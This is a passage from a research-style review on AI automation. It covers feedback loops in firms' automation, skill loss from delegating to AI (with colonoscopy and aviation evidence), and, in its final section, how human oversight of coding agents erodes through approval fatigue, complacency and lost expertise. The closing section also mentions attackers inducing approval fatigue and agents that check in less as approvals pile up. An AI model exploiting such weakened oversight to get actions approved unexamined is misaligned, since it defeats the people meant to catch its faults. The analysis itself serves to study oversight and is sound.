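If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss of sales:

joint optimum: *a* = (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*

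For an illustration, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suppose that AI costs 30% of the wage *w*, so *s* = 0.7*w*. Displaced workers recover 30% of their income and would have spent half of the rest on the firms' products, so *ℓ* = 0.5 × 0.7*w* = 0.35*w*. With *k* = *w*, the results are:

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Change in profit per original task | Fall in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
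| 1 | 35% | +6.1% of a wage | 25% |
| 2 | 53% | +4.6% | 37% |
| 5 | 63% | +2.2% | 44% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 49% |

A single firm chooses the joint optimum because it bears the whole loss in sales itself. With five firms, automating a task costs the firm that does it only 0.07*w* in sales and the other four a combined 0.28*w*. With very many firms, the lost sales and the friction use up the entire saving. Firms automate 70% of their tasks and gain nothing, although automating 35% would leave both owners and workers better off.

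A firm doesn't benefit from limiting automation alone, because its rivals' layoffs hurt it either way. A voluntary agreement would fail for the same reason. Universal basic income would raise sales, but in this model it wouldn't change how much firms automate, because the formula for *a* doesn't include the amount of other spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that automating it causes other firms, which is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.28*w* with five firms.

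The paper also tests some of the balancing loops. If wages fall by 10% while AI costs the same as before, automation with very many firms drops from 70% to 60% of tasks. The joint optimum also drops, from 35% to 28.5%, so most of the excess automation remains. Spending by owners helps a little. If owners spend half of their profits on the firms' products, five firms automate 58% of tasks instead of 63%. The excess disappears if displaced workers recover all of their income. If they move into better-paid jobs, firms automate too little.

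Prices fall in this model, but that doesn't save any jobs. Each firm produces the same amount whatever it automates, so when spending drops, firms sell the same quantity at lower prices. The model leaves out the response that nearly eliminated the extra unemployment in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, where customers' reaction to lower prices creates more job openings.

The model is also a one-shot game in which all the firms choose once, at the same moment. It has no stocks or delays, so it can't show a spiral or how long one would take. The feedback loop is also incomplete, because layoffs reduce sales but lower sales don't lead to more layoffs. The model explains why firms might ignore a loss of demand that they can all foresee. The paper presents this result as a weakness in how markets work, not as a diagnosis of a present crisis.

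### A region with two stable outcomes

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) does include the last step. It models local service firms, such as law practices and design studios, that all use AI already. A firm can keep a full team of specialists who work with the AI, or let the AI take over part of the team's work. A full team earns the firm more from each dollar of sales, but the firm has to pay the team even when business is slow, whereas it pays for AI only as orders come in. A shrinking market therefore makes automation more attractive.

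Take an invented region where a full team costs $100,000 a month and automating saves half of that. Clients elsewhere spend $150,000 a month with each firm, and local workers spend 60% of their wages on the firms' services. The firms' owners live outside the region. If all the firms keep their teams, each sells 150,000 + 0.6 × 100,000 = $210,000 a month. If they all automate, each sells $180,000. After paying for AI, a firm keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales with a full team and 65 cents without one. Its monthly profit is then:

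| | The other firms keep their teams | The other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm has a full team | $89,000 | $62,000 |
| This firm automates | $86,500 | $67,000 |

Each firm does best by doing what the others do, so the outcome is stable whether all firms keep their teams or all automate. Every firm earns more when all keep their teams ($89,000, against $67,000 when all automate), but once the others have automated, a firm that rebuilt its team alone would lose $5,000 a month.

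The tipping point in this example is where two-thirds of the firms have full teams. If firms look only at current profits, they all end up with full teams when more than two-thirds start with them, and all automate when fewer do. Now suppose firms look ahead, discounting future profits at 5% a year, and each gets a chance to reorganise at no cost about once every two years. Banerjee and Wang's formulas then give two possible futures from any starting share between 36% and 100%. In one, firms expect the market to shrink, so they automate and it shrinks. In the other, they expect it to grow, so they rebuild their teams and it grows.

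This changes which policies would work. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay those that keep their teams. If half of the firms in the example have automated, each automated firm would pay about $11,600 a month, and each firm with a team would receive the same amount. That is far more than the $1,250 a month a firm would otherwise lose by rebuilding its team. The policy costs the government nothing, and the payments can stop once every firm has a team again, because firms would then prefer to keep their teams. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, by contrast, firms would return to automating too much as soon as the tax ended. The tax could only shrink as displaced workers find new jobs and recover more of their income.

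A transfer alone may not be enough, because it can leave both futures possible. In that case, someone also has to persuade firms that the others will rebuild their teams. Rebuilding also costs money, and Banerjee and Wang find that letting automation continue can be better if very few teams are left.

The trap also depends on workers failing to replace their lost income. In the invented region, the automated outcome stops being stable if displaced workers quickly recover more than two-thirds of their lost earnings and keep spending them locally. Flexible wages also make the trap less likely. Money leaving the region, to the AI supplier and to owners who live elsewhere, contributes to the trap. A country that is home to large AI companies would lose less money this way, so the result may not carry over from a city to a whole economy.

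### Employment data from 2026

The first link in the loop is that AI reduces the number of jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in payroll records from the American company ADP, which covered 3.5 to 5 million employees a month until June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 4%. The sample includes only firms with records for the whole period, so it probably overstates growth in the wider economy.

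Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in jobs more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, and this gap had widened from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The declines among young workers were in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

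Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show smaller differences than the ADP records. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the paper, they add that their estimates have become more sensitive to method when they adjust for each firm's overall hiring.

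The most important detail for the loop is that the employment gap in the ADP data comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little contribution from layoffs or resignations. Some firms have nonetheless announced large layoffs and credited AI, including the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Banque de France's *Generative AI* similarly reports that in France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but fewer contracts are ending too. Employment is a stock, so it need not shrink when its inflow and outflow both slow down. Firms that use AI heavily do not differ significantly from others in total employment.

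Statistics Canada concluded that AI is not necessarily to blame for young people's trouble finding work (CityNews, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). This suggests a cause that affected jobs regardless of their exposure to AI, such as a weak economy, although AI could still have added to the decline.

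A drop in hiring reduces spending less sharply than layoffs do. Someone who never gets a first job has no salary to lose, and young workers earn less than experienced ones. (Over time, fewer junior jobs could also mean fewer experts.) In the ADP sample, total wages have probably not fallen yet, because employment has grown and base pay has changed little. The data therefore don't yet support the wage effect that causes most of the income loss in the Australian model.

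Firms' expectations about employment are mixed. Banque de France (2026) found that euro area manufacturing and services firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth, though this may be because growing firms are quicker to adopt AI. The French firms that Genre and Parpais describe expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over three years.

### From falling sales back to automation

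All of these figures concern jobs. Even if AI caused the whole decline in hiring of young people, that would support only the first link in the loop. To test the last link, researchers would need to track sales and automation in the same firms and see whether firms automate more after losing customers.

The models disagree about how a smaller market affects automation. In Banerjee and Wang's model, it leads to more automation. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model it makes no difference, and in their extended version, where AI also raises output, it gives firms less reason to automate because there are fewer sales to win from rivals. Moosavihaghighi's *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact* simulates the United States with a loop in which firms reinvest their profits from AI in more AI. If profits pay for automation, a fall in sales should slow it down, and the loop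 through consumer demand would be balancing. In the simulation, unemployment reaches 6.5% by 2035 without new policies, and 4.8% with AI taxes, retraining and employment quotas.

Even if falling sales lead to more automation, the loop may be weak. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative figure, each dollar of wages that automation replaces costs firms 35 cents in sales. If wages make up 60% of firms' sales and firms cut them in proportion, the lost 35 cents lead to another 21 cents of wage cuts. The loop gain is then 0.21, so an initial cut of $100 million grows to a total of about $127 million. For the gain to reach 1, firms would have to cut wages by $2.86 for every dollar of lost sales.

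Small staffing adjustments would hardly ever produce a response that large, but a firm that reorganises all at once can come closer. In the invented region, a $30,000 drop in sales makes it worthwhile to cut $50,000 from the payroll, or $1.67 for each dollar of lost sales. Local workers spend 60 cents of each dollar of wages on the firms' services, so the gain is 0.6 × 1.67, or 1, which is why the automated outcome can sustain itself. Researchers could look for such large responses in towns that lost a major employer for reasons unrelated to AI, by checking whether the remaining firms automated more than similar firms elsewhere.

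## Lost skills and dependence on AI agents

Workers can keep their jobs while slowly losing the ability to do them. Suppose an accountant lets an AI agent close the books each month. After two years without practice, she is slower and makes more mistakes. The agent's advantage over her has grown, so she gives it the quarterly accounts too. In this reinforcing loop, delegation erodes skill, and the loss of skill leads to more delegation. *Flight rules for clinical AI* describes the same cycle in aviation, where automation eroded pilots' skills and awareness, which led to a need for more automation.

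Most of the evidence is about how delegation to AI agents affects skill. Much less is about whether people with lower skill delegate more, and without that effect there is no feedback loop.

### Two equations for skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turned the loop into two equations. *H* is people's capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and *D* is the share of tasks they delegate. In each time step, capability changes by:

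change in *H* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first term represents learning. Its speed depends on a learning rate, α, and on what people already know, *H*. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning again. The factor (1 − *H*) slows progress near mastery, and (1 − *D*) limits learning to the tasks people still do themselves. The last term represents forgetting, which occurs at the rate β and increases with delegation.

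Delegation has its own equation:

change in *D* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

Here *K* is the AI's capability on the same scale as *H*. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The δ term represents social pressure, which leads people to copy others who delegate.

With the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5), a group with skill *H* = 0.8 gains about 0.005 of skill per step if it delegates 10% of its work, but loses about 0.011 per step if it delegates 60%. At 60%, its delegation also rises by 0.084 per step if the AI's skill is 0.9, and six-sevenths of that increase comes from social pressure. Delegation would keep rising even if the AI's skill were 0.25, far below the group's.

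The equations have two stable states. People either have full skill and delegate nothing, or have no skill and delegate everything. The tipping point between these states is a combination of skill and delegation, and small differences near it lead to opposite outcomes.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, reached a similar result with different equations and no social pressure. If a person always delegates the same share of tasks, the model has only one stable level of skill. With the default settings, someone who delegates half their tasks ends up at a third of full skill, whatever their initial skill. The model has two stable states only when people delegate more after seeing the AI outperform them. In that case, better AI makes the low-skill state easier to fall into. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show possible patterns, not to be a calibrated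 model of how people behave. The two papers agree partly because both assume that lower skill leads to more delegation.

### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

Park and colleagues' best-known claim is that human capability collapses once AI reaches about 85% of human level. They simulated 100 people for 200 steps at each of 50 levels of AI capability. Average human skill stayed above 0.8 when AI capability was below 0.8, but was 0.59 at a capability of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.9 and 0.05 at 0.95.

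The two equations contain no such threshold, because full skill remains stable in them at every AI level below 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to random fluctuations, which push some of the simulated people past the tipping point early. But the starting values also matter. With the AI at 0.85 and the baseline values, the tipping point lies at a skill of 0.94 and a delegation of 9%. The simulated people start at about 0.8 and 10%, so they are already past it, and the equations lead them to dependence even without random fluctuations. In the paper's supplement, people who start at 0.95 and 2% keep nearly all of their skill at every AI level below 1. The threshold of 0.85 therefore applies to a population with particular starting values, and a more skilled population would have a different one.

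To connect *K* to real systems, Park and colleagues divided AI models' scores on four benchmarks by those of human experts and averaged the results. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, just over the threshold, or 0.83 with a less generous estimate of its bar exam result. GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. By this measure, society crossed the threshold more than three years ago, which makes the threshold useless as a warning. This doesn't refute the model, since its steps have no fixed length in weeks or years and it includes no date for the collapse. Park and colleagues call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

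### How long recovery takes

Park and colleagues also claim that dependence is practically irreversible, because after a decade of delegation a society would need centuries of practice without AI to recover its skills. They estimate that recovering from zero takes about 1/(αε) steps, or 2,000 steps when α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01.

The first equation gives a much shorter time. If people stop using AI altogether, *D* is 0 and only learning remains:

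change in *H* = α(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)

Solving this for the time from no skill to half of full skill gives

time = ln(0.51 / (0.5 × 0.01)) / (1.01α) ≈ 4.6/α

With α = 0.05, that is about 92 steps. The estimate of 2,000 comes from the speed of learning at the start, when people know nothing. By the time they have a tenth of full skill, they learn ten times as fast. The paper's sensitivity analysis gives 77.8 steps, which matches the exact solution for people who start with 1% of full skill.

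Losing the skill takes longer than regaining it. With complete delegation and the baseline forgetting rate, capability takes about 130 steps to fall from 50% to 1%, compared with 78 to return to 50%. However long a step is, people who start with full skill and delegate everything for ten years would need at most about five and a half years of practice to regain half of it.

Dependence therefore lasts only if delegation stays high. It stays high in the model because people with no skill always find the AI better than themselves, and everyone around them is using it. If an employer removed the AI, work would be poor for a long time and then recover. This makes the problem one of people's choices rather than human memory, and employers, professional bodies and regulators can influence those choices.

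### What the school scores can show

The model's main empirical support comes from PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. The average maths score fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues fitted their first equation to 102 scores from 15 countries and report that it accounts for 94.6% of the variation with only three adjustable numbers.

These data cover almost no AI use. For *D*, Park and colleagues used the share of each country's population that was online, and the series ends in 2022, while OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November of that year. Internet access could also lower scores without any delegation of maths, for example by distracting pupils. *3G use reduces test score* (2025) examines the effect of mobile internet directly, using its gradual rollout and the results of more than 2.5 million PISA students. The fit also bypasses the second equation,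 because *D* comes from outside the model, so it can't test whether falling skill leads to more delegation, the feedback that creates the two stable states.

The count of three numbers is also doubtful. The equation needs a starting value for each country, because a single shared start would have given Indonesia and Finland the same score in 2003. Park and colleagues do not say where the starting values come from, but the natural source is each country's first score, which would add 15 numbers taken from the data. They count such numbers against a rival model of simple exponential decline, which has 16 in all. Counted the same way, their own model would have 18.

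The paper compares models using BIC, a measure that penalises a model for each adjustable number. Lower scores are better. The paper's model scores 521, against 547 for exponential decline and 541 for a separate straight line per country. Fifteen more adjustable numbers would raise its score to about 590, making it the worst of the three instead of the best.

Park and colleagues also estimated a forgetting rate from each of four studies, on schools, colonoscopy, satellite navigation and aviation. They fitted each rate to a single measured decline, which one adjustable number can always match. The calculation leaves out learning, so it counts every shortfall as forgetting.

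### Experiments and field studies

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than students without AI. After the researchers took the chatbot away, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it, probably because they had learned less rather than because they had forgotten what they knew. A second chatbot, with safeguards meant to protect learning, improved practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

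The comparison is with students who practised alone, so it shows that the chatbot users learned less, not that they lost a skill they once had. Park and colleagues cite it as preliminary support for their predictions about recovery, but it doesn't measure recovery. The students with the safer chatbot also had little to recover from.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a three-phase experiment with logic puzzles and a simulated AI assistant. When help cost less, participants asked for it more often, and those who asked for help did worse once it was removed. People who struggle may ask for more help, so the second result alone doesn't prove that the help caused the worse performance. The first result matters for the loop because it shows that delegation depends on the cost of help, an effect that neither of Park and colleagues' equations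 includes.

Experienced workers offer a better test of skill loss, and the most discussed evidence about them comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres. It compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

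The patients differed between the two periods. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that some of this difference remains after the statistical adjustments, and notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the numbers of adenomas and advanced adenomas per patient did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The study ended with the second period, so it did not measure recovery.

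In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did follow doctors after taking the AI away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The outcome was the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
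|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors seem to have improved, but that difference disappears after adjusting for differences between patients. The final figures are averages over a whole phase, so they could hide a short decline followed by a quick recovery. Three of the less experienced doctors also performed no more than 25 procedures in that phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval doesn't rule out a moderate loss. Even so, the study's design is better than the Polish one for detecting lasting harm, and it found no sign of it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, interprets another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as similarly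 reassuring.

Pilots have used automation for much longer. Park and colleagues cite *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014) for their aviation figure, a 38% decline, but that paper is about what pilots think about while automation flies the plane. The figure matches one in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), in which sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with various systems switched off. Six of them, or 38%, failed to fly the published heading after breaking off a landing, and seven missed the point at which they should have broken it off.

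Those pilots had no earlier test to compare with, so treating 38% as a decline assumes that nearly all of them would once have passed, and nobody retested them after practice. The study does show that some skills held up better than others. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the plane fairly well, though only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and its on-screen guidance off. They had far more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. A model with one capability and one forgetting rate can't represent this difference, and an employer who tests only the durable skills will miss the loss of the others.

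As evidence that lower skill leads back to more delegation, Park and colleagues point out that less experienced programmers accept more of an AI assistant's suggestions. This compares different people at one time. A test of the feedback loop would have to follow the same people long enough to see whether those whose unaided work gets worse later delegate more.

### Training fewer experts

An organisation can lose skills even if none of its staff forget anything, because experts retire. For example, a profession might have 1,000 experts, of whom 4% leave each year, while 40 people start an eight-year training each year. Employers might then give the trainees' routine work to agents and cut the intake to 20 a year.

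The number of experts stays the same for eight years because people already in training keep qualifying. By year 12 it has fallen to about 925. If employers then notice and immediately restore the old intake, the number still falls for another eight years, to about 806, and making up half of the shortfall takes 17 years more. In American payroll data, the employment gap among young workers in jobs exposed to AI came mainly from reduced hiring, which is how such a decline would begin.

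This matters only if the profession still needs 1,000 experts. If agents do most of the expert work as well, 800 may be enough, until the agents fail at something or people need to check them. Agents could also shorten the training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI and without it. Those trained with AI did better in their later, independent work. The study is weak evidence because it was retrospective and covered only six doctors, but its result is the opposite of the school experiment's.

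Statistics will be slow to show which effect is larger. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use track how people apply skills they already have, and contain little about how newcomers acquire them. Experiments measure learning, but only on a small scale. *AI as Teammate* (2026) observes that in medical training, a lost skill is easier to detect than one never learned, because an earlier assessment shows what the doctor could once do.

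Employers also have a weak incentive to maintain their staff's skills. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models how much firms invest in these skills when involving a worker who performs worse than the AI lowers output today but builds skill for later. If that worker then moves to a competitor, the competitor gets the benefit.

### Discarded procedures and switching costs

An organisation keeps some of its knowledge in manuals, forms, checklists and training courses. A firm whose agents handle all its refunds has no reason to update the instructions for doing them by hand. After a few changes to the firm's software and contracts, those instructions are wrong, and the people who could correct them may have left.

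Park and colleagues' model has a rough equivalent in ε, the ability to learn from nothing. They suggest that training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships keep it high. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time in their analysis from 77.8 steps to 28. The direction of the effect makes sense, but the model can't be used to estimate how much a good manual would help, because nobody has measured ε for an organisation.

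The cost of rebuilding a human team and its procedures can keep a firm using agents that it would no longer choose to adopt. Suppose a team costs a firm $1 million a year, and agents that do the same work cost $400,000. The firm switches to agents, and the supplier later raises the price to $1.3 million. A team would now be $300,000 a year cheaper, but hiring and training one and rewriting the procedures would cost $1 million, which would take more than three years to recover. If the firm wants its money back within two years, it will keep the agents until they cost $1.5 million a year.

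If agents cost between $1 million and $1.5 million, the firm therefore keeps them, even though it would have rejected them at that price at the start. This is dependency lock-in, a state in which returning to work without AI is very expensive or slow. It weakens the balancing loop in which high prices or poor results lead people to do the work themselves again. The longer the firm waits, the more of its former staff retire or move on, and the wider this price range becomes. Competition between suppliers limits how much each can charge, but a firm that switches agents still depends on them. The dollar figures here are invented. To estimate real ones, researchers would need to find out what it cost firms to abandon agents.

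### Practice without AI

The obvious remedy is to make people do part of their work without AI. Park and colleagues simulated this with the AI at 0.9. Skill ended at 0.159 of its full level without a rule, and at 0.305 when people had to do 20% of their tasks unaided. They correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but it is still less than a third of full skill. People had to do 40% of tasks unaided to get above half, which the researchers treat as the level needed for resilience.

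These results depend on how fast people learn compared with how fast they forget, and the paper uses two very different ratios. In the simulations, learning is less than twice as fast as forgetting (0.05 against 0.03). In the estimate from the colonoscopy study, it is 50 times as fast (1 against 0.02). The first equation gives the skill that people would eventually keep in each case:

| Tasks done without AI | Published simulation | Equation, simulation's rates | Equation, colonoscopy rates |
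|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 0.2% | 82% |
| 20% | 31% | 0.7% | 92% |
| 30% | 42% | 2% | 95% |
| 40% | 53% | 15% | 97% |

One day a week without AI ranges from nearly useless to nearly sufficient for preserving skills, depending on the column. The published results are probably higher than those in the next column because the simulation lets AI handle only 70% of tasks, so the simulated people always practise on the remaining 30%. The printed equations omit this limit.

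The colonoscopy study is a test of regular practice, because after the Polish centres introduced AI, the doctors still did 648 of the 1,382 procedures in the analysis (47%) without it. With the colonoscopy rates, the equation predicts that this much practice would preserve about 98% of their skill, yet detection fell by a fifth. So once the equation includes practice, the forgetting rate taken from the study no longer reproduces the study's result. If the fall was real, practising on almost half of the cases didn't prevent it. But the fall may have come from differences between patients, in which case the study gives no reason to require practice.

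The evidence from aviation is stronger. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did, and long-haul pilots, who make few landings, did worse than short-haul pilots. But practice has to resemble the situation people will face. When Casner and colleagues secretly made the airspeed readings unreliable, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Pilots who said they practised diagnosing odd instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because their airlines rehearsed only a few familiar failures.

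A similar failure preceded the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* recounts that the autopilot handed control to the crew after faulty airspeed readings, and that investigators listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the causes. Airline guidelines now recommend regular manual flying, and the US aviation regulator has issued several alerts recommending it too, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*. *Flight rules for clinical AI* reports that aviation's reforms began in the late 1970s but were not fully adopted until the late 1990s, and that crashes involving automation continued after that.

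For people who are still learning, changing how the AI helps may work better than banning it on certain days. Bastani and colleagues' safer chatbot protected most of the students' learning while they used it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* suggests asking users to try first, delaying the help, or giving only part of the answer. This is harder with agents than with chatbots, because people usually give an agent a task to avoid doing it themselves.

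Practice without AI can also mean missed polyps, depending on the doctor's experience. The AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so working without it did their patients no measurable harm. With the less experienced doctors, about eight more patients in every hundred had a polyp found when the AI was on. Making trainees work unaided would be justified only if they learned enough to make up for those missed polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting difference in either direction.

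An employer can find out what its own staff need by testing them without AI before introducing agents, then switching the agents off on randomly chosen days and comparing the results. The AI at the Polish centres already switched on and off automatically by date for a clinical trial. Repeating the test every few months would reveal a decline while people who remember how to do the work are still employed.

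## Weakening human oversight of agents

People who check an agent's work need skill, time and a reason to look. Losing any of the three can start to erode oversight, and each loss has its own feedback loop, so a remedy for one loop may not affect another.

### Three loops that reduce checking

In the volume loop, agents ask for more approvals than people can read:

requests per day → (−) time spent on each → (−) work finished → (+) work that managers expect → (+) requests per day

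Reviewers who spend less time on each approval request get more work out of their agents, and managers come to expect that output. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in silently, long before a failure gets through. The queue of requests creates a balancing loop. If reviewers refuse to hurry, the agents wait, everyone can see the backlog, and managers send less work. A setting that turns off approval requests removes this loop.

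The trust loop starts from an agent's good record:

trust in the agent → (−) share of actions checked → (+) faults found → (−) trust in the agent

Automation complacency is the habit of monitoring a machine less closely because it usually works. The trust may be deserved, but a clean record is weak evidence about rare faults. An agent that does serious damage on average once in every 1,000 actions has a 61% chance of completing 500 actions without doing any. That chance falls to 5% only after about 3,000 actions, and a clean record is evidence only if people would have noticed the damage. Less monitoring finds fewer faults, which can lead people to trust the agent more and monitor it even less. Faults that surface later can counteract this loop. Random checks at a fixed rate can too, because the checks keep finding faults however much people trust the agent.

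The knowledge loop is the cycle of delegation and lost skill, applied to checking. It is slower than the other two:

work delegated → (−) practice at the work → (+) ability to judge it → (−) work delegated

As with other skills, the last arrow has the least evidence. Regular practice without AI could balance the loop. Overseers could also balance it by taking back some of the work when they notice they no longer follow it.

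Careless approval looks the same whichever loop causes it. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so their repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) presents a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in based on its past interactions with the developer. If such a tool treats a tired developer's approvals as a sign of trust, it will ask less often, and the developer will check even less.

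### How people supervise coding agents

Most of the usage data come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI company Perplexity also considers approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to induce it.

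Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every command if nearly every command were safe.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest to click from the start. Most testers missed the command even when it came early. They had less to lose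 in a test environment than developers working on their own projects.

Users' oversight habits also change over months. An Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions (reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*), while experienced users did so in over 40% (summarized in gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions*, 2026). Anthropic notes that part of the increase may come from users changing the default setting because they prefer a more independent agent once they know what it can do (reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

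Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have replaced approval with monitoring and step in only when needed. They may also interrupt more because they have turned off the approval prompts, where users who approve every action can refuse one without interrupting. We therefore can't tell from interruption rates alone whether people intervene more or less overall. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so there was also less to correct.

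People seem to watch much more closely whether an agent is doing what they want than whether it is doing something dangerous. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watch the output and intervene when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), while only 34% chose risky or destructive commands as a reason. Only 20% log or audit what their agents do. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests.

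*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, is further evidence that a steady rate of user intervention doesn't guarantee equally secure code. Users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, whether they wrote some of the code or left all of it to the agent. Yet code left entirely to agents introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the work and 0.12 when people worked alone. The projects may have differed in other ways that affected security.

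Developers who give their agents more autonomy also don't appear to compensate with other checks. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approve at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who give their agents more autonomy approve more actions without a close look and don't use more safeguards. These are self-reports from a single survey of volunteers, so they can't show that anyone's habits changed.

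The survey casts doubt on one possible balancing loop, in which news of accidents makes people more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve actions more loosely, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. An accident in one's own project may have more effect than news of someone else's.

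Some oversight may also be moving away from individual approvals. *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* (Neely, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's report on its own workforce. The share of agent sessions that staff devoted to managing agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output grew from 10% to 22% in six months. Not all of this work is oversight, but a good monitor could replace thousands of approvals.

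### The argument that overseeing weakens the overseer

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The more a machine does, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and concludes that overseeing them erodes people's ability to do so.

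They argue that someone using an agent is trying to get a task done while also being expected to judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for approval. People get tired, start judging its work by signs such as fluent writing, and become passive monitors who lose track of what the system is doing. Over time, they also lose the skills they would need to judge it.

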